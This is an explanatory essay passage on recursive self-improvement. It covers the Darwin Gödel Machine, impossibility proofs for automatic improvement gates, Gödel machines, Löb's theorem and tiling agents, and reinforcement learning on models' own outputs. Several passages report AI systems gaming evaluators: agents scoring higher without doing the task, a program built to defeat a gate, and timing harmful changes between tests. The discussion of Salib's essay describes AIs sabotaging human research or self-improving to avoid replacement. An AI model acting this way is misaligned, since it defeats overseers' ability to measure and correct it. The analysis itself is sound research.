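By 2025, language models could make the kind of change to ordinary code that EURISKO could not. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues used one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a program that lets the model open files, edit them and run commands. The agents edit this program but not the model.

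The process starts with one simple agent in an archive, and then repeats these steps:

1. The system picks an agent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have a better chance, but any agent that can still edit code may be picked.
2. A language model reads the record of a task on which the agent did badly and suggests an improvement to the agent's code.
3. The agent edits a copy of its own code to make this improvement.
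4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and automatic tests mark its work.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained better tools, such as one that replaces a few lines without rewriting the whole file, and had begun to make several attempts at a problem and choose among them.

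A rise like this could partly be luck, because the best scorer among many agents will tend to be one that was lucky. Suppose 80 agents each attempt 200 tasks, with a 20% chance of solving each one. Their scores will have a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points, and the best score will typically be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, or 27%. That is far short of 50%, so luck cannot explain most of the gain.

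Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran two restricted versions. In one, the original agent did all the editing, so later agents could not use their better tools to make further improvements. The other kept no archive and built each new agent from the latest one. Both did worse than the full system. The first comparison suggests that the agents got better at improving agents. The second suggests that it helps to keep versions that don't look promising yet.

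This meets the definition of recursive self-improvement, but people had fixed a good deal in advance:

| | EURISKO | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What it edited | heuristics, kinds of slot, some of its own code | the program around a language model |
| Where changes came from | heuristics, some of which it had written | a language model |
| What judged them | simulated battles and other experiments, worth, and Lenat | coding benchmarks |
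| What it could not change | the rules of the game and a small protected level of code | the language model, the benchmarks, and the rules for choosing agents and keeping them |

The language model is the most important item in the last column. It had been trained on a huge amount of code written by people, so it could suggest sensible changes, whereas Lenat had needed six years to find a format in which simple changes made sense. The agents therefore got much of what EURISKO lacked from an outside model that they used but could not improve.

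The benchmarks measured how well an agent repaired software, but they were also used to estimate how well it could improve agents. This is reasonable because improving an agent is itself a programming task, but the two abilities can differ. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), a successor, found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would be. It therefore chose which agents to build on based on how well their descendants had performed.

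*Hyperagents* (2026) described agents that could also edit the procedure that produced their edits, as EURISKO had done with H12, and could work on tasks other than programming. The benchmark tasks still came from outside the program. Self-improving agents have, in some runs, scored higher without doing the intended task.

A system could also change its evaluator. EURISKO did this to some extent, because until Lenat protected part of the code, H59 could alter the records that determined its own worth. A present-day system might use one language model to write changes and another to review them, and be able to replace both. If the old reviewer chose its replacement, its blind spots would remain, and a new reviewer that judged itself might simply approve. An outside judge could decide whether to accept the new reviewer, but that judge would then be the real evaluator.

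### Why no automatic gate is perfect

These systems raise the question of how good an automatic evaluator could ever be. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study one that they call a gate. It is a program that compares the current version of a system with a proposed new version, and always stops and answers either "accept" or "reject". They would like a gate to have two properties:

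- **Soundness.** It accepts only real improvements.
- **Completeness.** It accepts every real improvement.

Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can be both sound and complete if it must work for all possible programs. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

They use a very simple standard. A program scores 1 if, when given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Let *p* be the current version, which outputs 0 and so scores 0. The new version *q* runs the gate on *p* and *q*, and then does the opposite of what the gate's answer calls for:

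- if the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0;
- if the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1.

To do this, *q* must have access to its own text, which Kleene's theorem guarantees is possible. If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0, which is no better than *p*, so the gate has accepted a program that isn't an improvement. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

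Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to what Rice's theorem already implies. Their proof adds an explicit example of a program that defeats the gate by predicting the gate's answer. They compare this to a self-improving system learning what its reviewer likes.

No program can search any list of proposals and always return an improvement, or correctly report that there is none, even if it can read the code that produces the list. This task is easier than judging every proposal correctly, but Moser and colleagues construct, for any such search, a list on which it fails. The first item is a program *q* that outputs 0 if the search returns *q* and 1 if it doesn't. Every other item is a copy of the current version. If the search returns *q*, then *q* is not an improvement. If it returns a copy or reports that there is no improvement, then *q* is an improvement that it missed.

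Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time on every pair of programs. Because the gate always stops, a second program can run the gate on every possible sequence of tosses and calculate the exact probability that it accepts. If the second program accepts whenever that probability is at least one-half, it will always be right, but the first proof shows that no such program exists.

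Hiding the gate's code is more useful in practice. A system that can't read the gate can't build *q* from it. The program that defeats the gate still exists, so the guarantee is still false, but the system may never find that program. Moser and colleagues warn that this protection weakens over time, because each acceptance or rejection gives the system some information about how the gate works.

They also say that the theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person. But if a computer could in principle simulate the person's judgment, and the person always gave an answer, the same construction would work against them. People are still useful here because they may know what they want even when the test leaves it out.

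The theorem is about the worst case, so a gate might correctly judge every program it is given in practice and fail only on contrived ones like *q*. Moser and colleagues stress that they have not shown self-improvement to be impossible. The limit they prove also doesn't come from incomplete self-understanding. The designers in the theorem know exactly what they want and have stated it in one sentence, but they still cannot build a perfect gate, because a program may run for any length of time before it shows whether it meets the standard.

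### What a time limit restores

The problem goes away if the gate has limits. Moser and colleagues limit the time for producing each proposal, the time for testing it, and the number of proposals. The gate can then test the current version, test each proposal in turn, and return the first one that scores higher than the current version.

Suppose a search considers at most 100 proposals, allowing one minute to produce each and ten minutes to test it. Testing the current version takes up to ten more minutes, so the search takes at most 100 × 11 + 10 = 1,110 minutes, or eighteen and a half hours. The search returns a proposal only if it scores higher than the current version within the time limit. If all the proposals arrive on time and at least one meets that condition, the search will find one that does.

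The program *q* no longer causes a problem. To do the opposite of what the search calls for, it would have to run the whole search inside itself. The search includes tests that may last as long as the time limit, so *q* runs out of time before it can answer and scores 0.

Systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine already work within such limits, since their agents have finite time and attempt a finite set of tasks. But the guarantee covers only the score measured within the time limit, not how the program would do with more time. Moser and colleagues prove that one can improve while the other gets worse.

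### A rising score and a falling one

Suppose a program is tested on ten questions, with one minute allowed for each. Its true score is the number it answers correctly, however long it takes. The first version answers all ten correctly but takes two minutes on each, so its true score is 10 and its measured score is 0.

The next version answers the first question correctly at once, and gets the last question wrong. It still takes two minutes to answer each of the other eight correctly. Its measured score is 1, so the gate accepts it, although its true score has fallen to 9. Each later version does the same with one more question at each end of the list:

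| Version | Right at once | Right after two minutes | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After 4 updates | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate works perfectly at every step, since each new version has a higher measured score than the one before. But after five updates, the program has lost half of its ability. This decline involves no attempt to trick the gate and doesn't require any version to have information about it.

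Moser and colleagues chose these versions to prove that this can happen, but their proof doesn't establish how often it does. A version that answered one question faster and kept its answers to the other nine would also have passed the gate. The gate doesn't distinguish between the two versions, so the system adopts whichever it happens to propose first. In practice the harmful version may well be easier to find, since a program can often save time by skipping a slow step that some of its correct answers depend on.

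Researchers often discuss such cases as examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people start to optimise it. Moser and colleagues cite David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish several ways this happens. One is luck, as in the calculation about 80 equally good agents. Another is mistaking a sign of success for its cause. Heuristics with their names on many discoveries were usually good, but H59 did not become good by adding its name to discoveries. A proxy can also be reliable for ordinary cases and fail for extreme ones, as the Traveller rules did when EURISKO designed fleets that the rule writers had never imagined.

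In the example with ten questions, a longer time limit would reveal the loss. With three minutes for each question, the original version would score 10 and the first update 9, so the gate would reject the update. Longer tests take more time to run, so Moser and colleagues suggest using the short limit for most updates and a longer one from time to time. Someone who ran the three-minute test after the second update would find that the score had fallen from 10 to 8, and could go back to the original.

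That works only if they have kept the original, or at least its score on the longer test. The final version has no slow answers left, so it scores 5 on both tests, and someone who tested only that version would see no disagreement. The gap between the two tests shrinks as the damage grows, falling with each update from 10 to 8, 6, 4, 2 and then 0. This is a good reason to keep an archive of old versions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and to retest them whenever the test changes.

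A system might also learn when the longer tests take place and propose harmful changes between them. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could fall in that case. A longer time limit helps only with questions in the test, so the program could still lose an ability that no question covers, as the sorting program lost its warning.

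## A machine that rewrites itself only with proof

A machine might avoid losing abilities that no test covers if it changed itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. *Gödel Machines*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), describes such a machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after it but evaluates changes by test scores instead of proofs.

### How a Gödel machine works

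The machine starts with two programs, both of which it can overwrite. One acts in the world and can be any existing learning method. The other searches for proofs.

Its designers also give it axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. They cover:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the software the machine starts with;
- whatever the designers know about the environment, which may be no more than a range of possibilities;
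- rewards and costs, such as a penalty when a robot hits an obstacle;
- the utility function *u*, which expresses the overall goal as a number, such as the total reward the machine can expect in the rest of its life;
- arithmetic and probability.

The software has to contain a description of itself, which is possible for the same reason that a program can print its own text. The machine can also add facts by reading part of its memory, including inputs from the world, and recording the contents as a theorem. It skips anything that reading would change, such as the pointer to the instruction it is running. So the machine can learn a fact that its designers didn't know, but it needs axioms that let it work out what the fact means for its goal.

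The proof searcher looks for a theorem of this form:

u(switch to the new code) > u(keep running the present code)

When it has proved one, the machine switches, if there is still time. The new code may replace everything, even the proof searcher.

To find proofs, the searcher runs programs that write them, and gives shorter programs more time. This is thorough but can be extremely slow. If the right program is 100 bits long and needs a million steps, the search could take about 2¹⁰⁰ × 1,000,000 steps, or 40 billion years at a billion billion steps a second. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will speed up its own searcher. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of some subroutine is worth the small effort, without calculating either side of the inequality exactly.

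### What the optimality claim covers

Schmidhuber proves that any switch the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that switching now is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find something else. The proof is short because the value of running the present code already includes the value of anything it might find later.

Suppose the machine has 100 hours to live and earns 1 point an hour. It has found a program that earns 2 points an hour but does no more searching, so switching is worth 200 points. If the present searcher would take 50 hours to find a program that earns 10 points an hour, waiting is worth 50 + 500 = 550 points, so a machine with true axioms could not prove that it should switch now. If the search would take 90 hours, waiting is worth only 90 + 100 = 190 points, and the machine should switch, provided it can prove this.

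The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that the new program is the best possible. It also takes *u* as given, whether or not *u* describes what the designers want.

Schmidhuber requires the axioms to be consistent, but the guarantee also needs them to be true. Consistent axioms can still be false, for example if they imply that a memory chip never fails. A machine with such axioms could prove that a rewrite was an improvement when it was a disaster.

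No automatic test can accept every improvement and nothing else, so a Gödel machine gives up the improvements it cannot prove. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because he thinks that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt improvements without proof. AlphaGo Zero's designers, for example, kept new versions because those versions won matches. A Gödel machine could use match results too, but it would have to prove from its axioms about probability that the results made switching the better bet.

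### A new goal judged by the old one

A Gödel machine may rewrite its utility function only after proving that the new one is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber presents this requirement as a safeguard because it prevents the machine from adopting a bogus goal with enormous rewards attached, but it also preserves any omissions in the designers' original function.

Suppose a delivery robot's utility function counts parcels delivered, and its designers forgot to mention gardens. The robot takes shortcuts across flower beds and delivers 100 parcels a day. It considers a new utility function that also subtracts points for crushed flowers. It would then walk around the gardens and deliver only 90. The robot judges the change by its current function, under which it loses 10 parcels a day, so it rejects the new function even though its designers would prefer it.

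The old goal can sometimes give the robot a reason to fill the gap. If angry residents lock their gates and deliveries drop to 80 a day, caring about flowers would let the robot deliver 10 more. But a third utility function, which protects flowers only where the owner would notice the damage, might allow 95 deliveries. If the robot would soon find that function, it waits for it. The robot learns to care about gardens only as far as this helps it deliver parcels.

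Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that rewrites itself when it can prove the change does no harm. Anything the utility function leaves out can then change by accident, as the warning did in the sorting program.

A correct proof can even lead the machine to make itself stupid. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that gets the most utility by repeating one simple action forever, as fast as it can. Such a machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Designers who wanted it to stay intelligent would have had to include that goal in the utility function.

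### Löb's theorem

A Gödel machine also has to reason about its own later reasoning. If the new code will switch again whenever it proves the right kind of theorem, the present machine needs some assurance that those theorems will be true. The mathematician Martin Löb published a result in 1955 that shows why this is difficult.

Let *T* be a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and has axioms a computer could list. Write □P for "*T* proves P". Löb's theorem is:

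If *T* proves □P → P, then *T* proves P.

*T* can prove "if *T* can prove P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove, even though the principle sounds harmless.

The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself, as Kleene's programs do. S means "if *T* proves S, then P". Assume that *T* proves □P → P, and reason inside *T*:

1. Suppose *T* proves S. Then it proves "if □S, then P", because that is what S means.
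2. If *T* proves S, it can also prove that it does, by checking the proof. So it proves □S, and therefore P. This gives □S → □P.
3. We assumed □P → P, so □S → P.
4. But that is exactly S, so *T* has now proved S.
5. Since *T* has proved S, it also proves □S.
6. From steps 3 and 5, *T* proves P.

Löb's theorem immediately implies Gödel's result that such a theory can't prove its own consistency. Let P be "0 = 1". If *T* proved its own consistency, it would prove that it never proves 0 = 1, which implies □P → P. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove 0 = 1.

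### Trusting a successor

Suppose a machine reasons in *T* and takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't examine every future action of the successor, so it tries to prove that whenever the successor proves in *T* that an action is safe, the action is safe.

If P is the claim that a dangerous action, such as emptying a chemical tank into a river, is safe, then the general statement implies □P → P, so *T* proves P by Löb's theorem. The same argument works for every other action, so a machine that could prove its successor trustworthy in this way could prove that every action is safe, and its proofs of safety would be worthless.

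The machine can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Suppose T₀ is ordinary arithmetic, T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A machine that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. But each successor can prove less than its parent, and the one that uses T₀ can't approve any successor this way. A machine that starts with T₅₀ therefore gets fifty rewrites. A machine that combines all these theories into one still gets only finitely many, because its first successor must use some particular Tₙ, which leaves n more.

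This seems to affect the Gödel machine. When people ask Schmidhuber what stops a later rewrite from being destructive, he replies that the machine makes the first change only if it has proved that change useful for all later changes. But Löb's theorem gives a reason to doubt that the machine can prove this, at least when the new code will go on making discoveries that the old code can't check in advance.

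### Attempts to get round the obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) wanted to design agents that would approve successors much like themselves, with similar goals, and whose successors would do the same without end. They compared this to a repeating pattern of tiles. Their most straightforward design failed because of Löb's theorem, a problem that became known as the Löbian obstacle.

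The decline from theory to theory is avoidable. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each agent can prove that it should activate the next, and none falls below a fixed level of reasoning power.

Some endless series have another fault, the procrastination paradox. Suppose a machine has to press a button, but any day will do. Today's machine proves that tomorrow's machine will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing. Tomorrow's machine reasons the same way about the day after, and no machine ever presses the button.

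A simpler remedy is to let the successor think but not act. If it finds a proof that a particular action is safe, the first machine can check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests that for a machine rewriting itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change. Lenat restricted EURISKO this way by protecting some of its code. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a call for help with tiling research, also preferred to assume that some top level of the learning method stays fixed. That might make it easier to argue that the machine will behave well, and the rest of the machine could still become very powerful. But it could never correct an omission in the fixed part.

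Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares took up the wider problem of reasoning about smarter successors in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). A machine can't foresee every decision a smarter successor will make, because if it could, it could make the same decisions itself. So it has to trust the successor on general grounds, as a chess beginner can be confident that a grandmaster will beat him without knowing which moves she will play.

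Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, replaces certainty with probability. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and improves those probabilities over time. A reasoner that uses it comes to trust its own later probabilities, in a precise sense, without having to prove that they are right. This covers beliefs, but a machine that builds successors also has to choose actions. LessWrong's list of posts on this subject, *tiling agents*, includes a 2018 post titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard" and shows that the researcher Abram Demski was still looking for collaborators in November 2024.

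Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, adds that a good property usually can't tile by itself. Suppose an honest machine builds an honest successor because it checks its work carefully. If that successor is honest but careless, its own successor may be dishonest. To show that honesty lasts, we have to show that carefulness lasts too, along with anything else the argument relies on. Designers who know they want honesty could therefore lose it by leaving out carefulness.

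### Would the machine refuse?

A machine that builds something smarter than itself has the same problem its designers had. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that the machine may therefore decline to build it. Smarter AI is dangerous to people because it may have different goals and be better at pursuing them, and Salib thinks a self-improved AI would be dangerous to the AI that built it for the same reason.

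An AI seems to have one advantage over people. Its goal may be written in its code, so it could copy the goal into its successor. But if the goal is to maximise the paper clips that *it* makes, the successor would try to maximise its own output and would compete with the original AI for steel.

Even giving a successor the same objective may not help, because an AI may not learn the goal its designers wrote. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained a system to open chests with keys. Keys were scarce during training, so it learned to collect every one. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it went on collecting keys it didn't need. Similarly, training an AI to make paper clips might teach it to value bending metal. If it trained a successor on the same objective, the successor might discover that casting is faster and value that instead. The successor would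 make more paper clips but would be a failure to the first AI, which wanted metal bent.

The first AI couldn't easily pass on its love of bending, because that love is spread across billions of numbers it can't interpret. This is the same argument from incomplete self-understanding, with a machine as the designer. But here people would benefit if the trait were left out, because they wanted paper clips and didn't care about bending.

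Salib also considers safer kinds of improvement. An AI could make exact copies of itself, but copies with self-centred goals would compete, and large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended. It could run on faster hardware, but building a chip factory would be hard to hide from people, and thinking much faster might change what it valued.

Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and giving a successor its own goals. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easiest and passing on goals is hardest. Most people can follow the argument that AI is risky, few can improve AI, and nobody knows how to make it share our goals reliably. He concludes that AIs of roughly human ability would want to pause, which would give people time to work out how to pass on goals first. If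 this turned out to be easy, people could probably do it too.

Salib recognises that competition might push AIs to improve themselves anyway, as it seems to push companies. He replies that the first such AIs would be few, and might cooperate by showing each other their code or even sabotage human research. People could also improve AI with narrow systems that have no concept of their own goals, which he calls a serious danger but doesn't count as self-improvement. This exception is large, since neither AlphaGo Zero nor the Darwin Gödel Machine had to consider whether its successor would share its goals.

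A bigger problem is that an AI could recognise the danger and still have reason to risk it. Suppose it would achieve 10 units of what it wants by staying as it is, 100 if it improved and kept its goal, and none if it improved but lost its goal. It should improve whenever its chance of keeping the goal is above 10%. If it expects people to replace it soon, so that it would achieve only 1 unit by waiting, a chance above 1% is enough. Salib mentions that people tend to stop running obsolete models and treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct research, but it could also be a reason for them to gamble on improving themselves.

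### Machines that act on evidence

Löb's theorem prevents a machine from proving that everything it proves is true. Most people trust arithmetic without such a proof because it has worked for a long time. A machine that tests its successors can likewise trust them based on how well they perform, without a proof.

Replacing "proves" with "believes" does not automatically remove the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief face the same obstacle. Suppose an ideal reasoner believes everything that follows from its beliefs and always knows what it believes. If it also thinks, of every statement, "if I believe this, it is true", then the steps of Löb's proof lead it to believe everything. The paper offers two logics that avoid this.

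A machine that uses probabilities can allow for the chance that it is wrong. Schmidhuber thinks this may be the most realistic kind of Gödel machine, because real hardware makes errors and even a checked proof is only probably correct. The Löbian obstacle therefore matters much less for a machine that only needs to be right 99.9% of the time than for one that requires certainty.

But small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 0.3% chance of a disastrous error, the machine has a 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of getting through a thousand of them. Testing can't easily rule out a risk of this size. By the same calculation, a successor that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a thousand tests in a row, even if the tests resemble what it will meet in use.

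*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a recent technical note, reaches a related conclusion about agents that can't perfectly predict what their modified selves will choose. In its model, the prediction error carries over to the result without growing, but it remains a permanent obstacle unless it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. For example, a machine that could lose up to 1 point of utility with each rewrite could lose 100 points over a hundred rewrites, but if the possible loss started at 1 point and halved each time, the total could never exceed 2.

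Evidence, like proof, doesn't help with a missing goal. The delivery robot could carefully test the utility function that protects flowers, find that using it means delivering ten fewer parcels a day, and confidently reject it. The robot would need evidence about what its designers wanted, and a reason to act on that evidence.

### Yampolskiy's other limits

Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, collects many more reasons why self-improvement might stall. Some would apply even to a machine whose designers had left nothing out:

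| Possible limit | Does it concern omissions? |
|---|---|
| Physics limits speed, memory and energy. | No |
| Some problems, such as checkers, already have a perfect solution, and no program can solve certain others. | No |
| The machine may put off a good change for ever. | No |
| Almost every change makes the machine better at some things and worse at others. | Yes. Someone has to decide how much each thing counts, and a forgotten one counts for nothing. |
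| Nobody knows how to test for intelligence above one's own level. | Yes. The test may miss whatever the tester lacks. |
| A machine may harm itself for a large enough reward, or tamper with its reward signal. | Yes, if the goal mentions the reward but not what the reward was for. |
| Skill at designing software may not go with other qualities people want. | Yes. Those qualities may not improve as the machine does. |

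Yampolskiy credits the last of these to the philosopher David Chalmers. The sorting program's warning was a quality of this kind.

One item on the list is a poor analogy. Yampolskiy suggests that producing more intelligence might be impossible for the same reason that a perpetual motion machine is, but a machine can draw on sources outside itself, as Ashby's stoker drew on coal.

Yampolskiy suspects that self-improving systems will all converge on the same design, whatever their first versions looked like, because they will all look for the smallest program with the greatest possible intelligence. If so, the first designers' mistakes would disappear, which conflicts with the argument from incomplete self-understanding. He admits that the systems may not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, if several programs are equally good, or if the systems adapt to different environments. He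 also expects their goals to converge, but on staying in existence and acquiring resources, neither of which would lead the delivery robot to care about flowers.

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proved that a program that keeps rewriting itself without outside input gains very little information. To reproduce its millionth version, you need only the first version and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits to write. So the millionth version contains at most about 20 bits more than the first, apart from a small fixed amount for the instructions. It may still be far more capable, since AlphaGo Zero learned superhuman Go from rules that fit on a page. But if the first version contains nothing about what people value, 20 bits are enough to answer only twenty yes-or-no questions about their values.

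## Language models trained on their own output

If a program that rewrites itself without outside input gains only about 20 bits in a million versions, the later versions depend almost entirely on what the first one contains. A language model's first version, the base model, contains a great deal because developers train it to predict text that people wrote. They often then train it further on its own answers. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this further training gives the model anything the base model lacked.

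### What text records and what it leaves out

Most writers would continue the sentence "She had promised not to tell him, so when he asked, she..." with something like "changed the subject", and few with "told him everything". A model that predicts this well must have something that works like knowledge of promises and secrets. Its developers never wrote a rule about promises, and would probably have written a bad one if they had tried. The people who wrote its training text were writing about people who make promises, without explaining what promises are.

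A specification contains only what its authors can state about themselves, but text also records what people do. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, for example, would have written false explanations of why they chose the stockings on the right. A model trained only on those explanations would learn a false theory. If its training data also included the shop's sales figures for each position on the table, it could learn that position affected the shoppers' choices.

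Text still leaves a lot out. People rarely write down what everyone around them already knows, and they hide things they are ashamed of. Some people also write far more than others. Nobody has fully explained in words how to ride a bicycle. These gaps are in the written record itself, so they can persist even if the designers understand themselves perfectly.

Training text also doesn't mark which parts are worth copying. It contains both honest and fraudulent letters, and both correct and incorrect proofs, and a base model learns to continue all of them. Training the model on all its own answers would only reproduce that mixture, so something has to select the better answers.

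### When checking is easier than answering

The model itself might do the picking, since checking an answer, like checking a proof, is often easier than finding it.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models gain from this. A base model wrote 128 answers to each question, and the same model then judged each answer. The researchers kept the answers it rated highly and calculated

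gap = accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all the answers.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 50 are right. It approves and keeps 40 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. Of the 70 kept answers, 40 are right, or 57%, so the gap in accuracy between the kept answers and all the answers is 7 percentage points. Training on the kept answers should raise the model's ordinary accuracy to about 57%. If the model had approved right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero and training should not raise its accuracy.

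| Task | Model | Accuracy of all answers | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | Qwen-1.5, 0.5 billion weights | 11.3% | −1.4 |
| School arithmetic | Qwen-1.5, 7 billion | 53.2% | 7.4 |
| School arithmetic | Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 71.7% | 6.8 |
| Trivia | Qwen-2, 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 |
| Small sudoku puzzles | Qwen-2, 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| Small sudoku puzzles | Qwen-2, 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 |

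The argument from incomplete self-understanding predicts the trivia result. A model that never learned who won an election can't recognise the correct answer either, so judging its own answers doesn't help. The sudoku result is more surprising, because checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in, yet only the largest models could check grids well enough to benefit. Answers that are easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check.

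The gains also run out quickly. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on arithmetic, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it fell no more slowly in larger models than in smaller ones. Part of the first round's improvement came from the models learning to put their answers in the required format. Over the rounds, the models also solved fewer problems when allowed many attempts, probably because they settled on wrong answers that they had approved. This decline stopped when the researchers checked the models' answers against the correct ones, but continued when a larger model judged them, because it also approved some wrong answers.

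### Was it there already?

When correct answers are available, developers can use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a computer checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way became much better at mathematics and programming, and many people thought the models were discovering new ways to reason, as AlphaGo Zero had discovered new openings in Go.

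Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving base models more attempts. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over a set of problems. A model with a 1% chance per attempt will probably fail if it tries once, but in 256 attempts it has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If its chance per attempt is zero, more attempts don't help. So pass@256 should show roughly which problems a model can solve at all, while pass@1 shows how reliably it solves them.

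Reinforcement learning made one model far more reliable on competition problems, but the model solved slightly fewer of them when given 256 attempts at each. On 2,000 problems used for training, pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On similar problems that were not in the training set, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

This can easily happen. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt. It will almost certainly solve all ten if it gets 256 attempts at each. Training then raises its chance to 80% on six of them and lowers it to zero on the other four. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 48%, but it can now solve only six of the problems.

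Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models solved. Of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved all but one of them.

A model could reach a correct number by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 arithmetic questions that it rarely got right. The pattern was the same in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

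They suggest that language models differ from Go programs because a language model can give so many possible answers. A Go program that begins with random moves still finishes its games, and one side wins. A language model that began with random words would almost never solve anything, so it has to start from what it learned from text. Answers far from that text are mostly nonsense, so training keeps the model close to what it could already do.

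By contrast, training a small model on solutions written by a stronger model raised its success rate however many attempts it was given. This fits the information-theoretic version of the argument, because the stronger model is a source of information outside the loop.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, what limits these models is what they learned from text, not what their designers understood.

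### Replies from further training

A model can learn to solve new problems during training even as the total number it can solve falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so the total fell.

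They blame this on training the model on problems it can already solve. During training, the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, its chance of success per attempt is probably around 1 in 8, so its chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 1 in 700 trillion. More practice on that problem can't noticeably improve pass@256, but it does make the model favour the solutions it already uses. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

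When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's. The model had no successful attempts to learn from, but training can also make failed attempts less likely. This makes other attempts more likely, including some that may be right.

A common training method can't do this, because it scores each attempt relative to the rest of its group:

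score = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

Here *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt in eight is correct, it scores about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every *r* equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from its hardest problems. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by having a teacher model write solutions to problems at or just beyond the edge of what each model could solve. There were three rounds of about 20 problems, with reinforcement learning after each set of solutions. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

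That is a large gain from about sixty problems. But the teacher supplied the missing ideas, so the result shows only that a model may need little outside help, not that it can do without any.

Others have suggested that earlier experiments were too short. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what a model could solve. But *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, on a model with a trillion weights, in which pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper describes the early gains as new reasoning patterns that had been "dormant" after the first stage of training, which is close to the opposing view.

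### New skills from old ones

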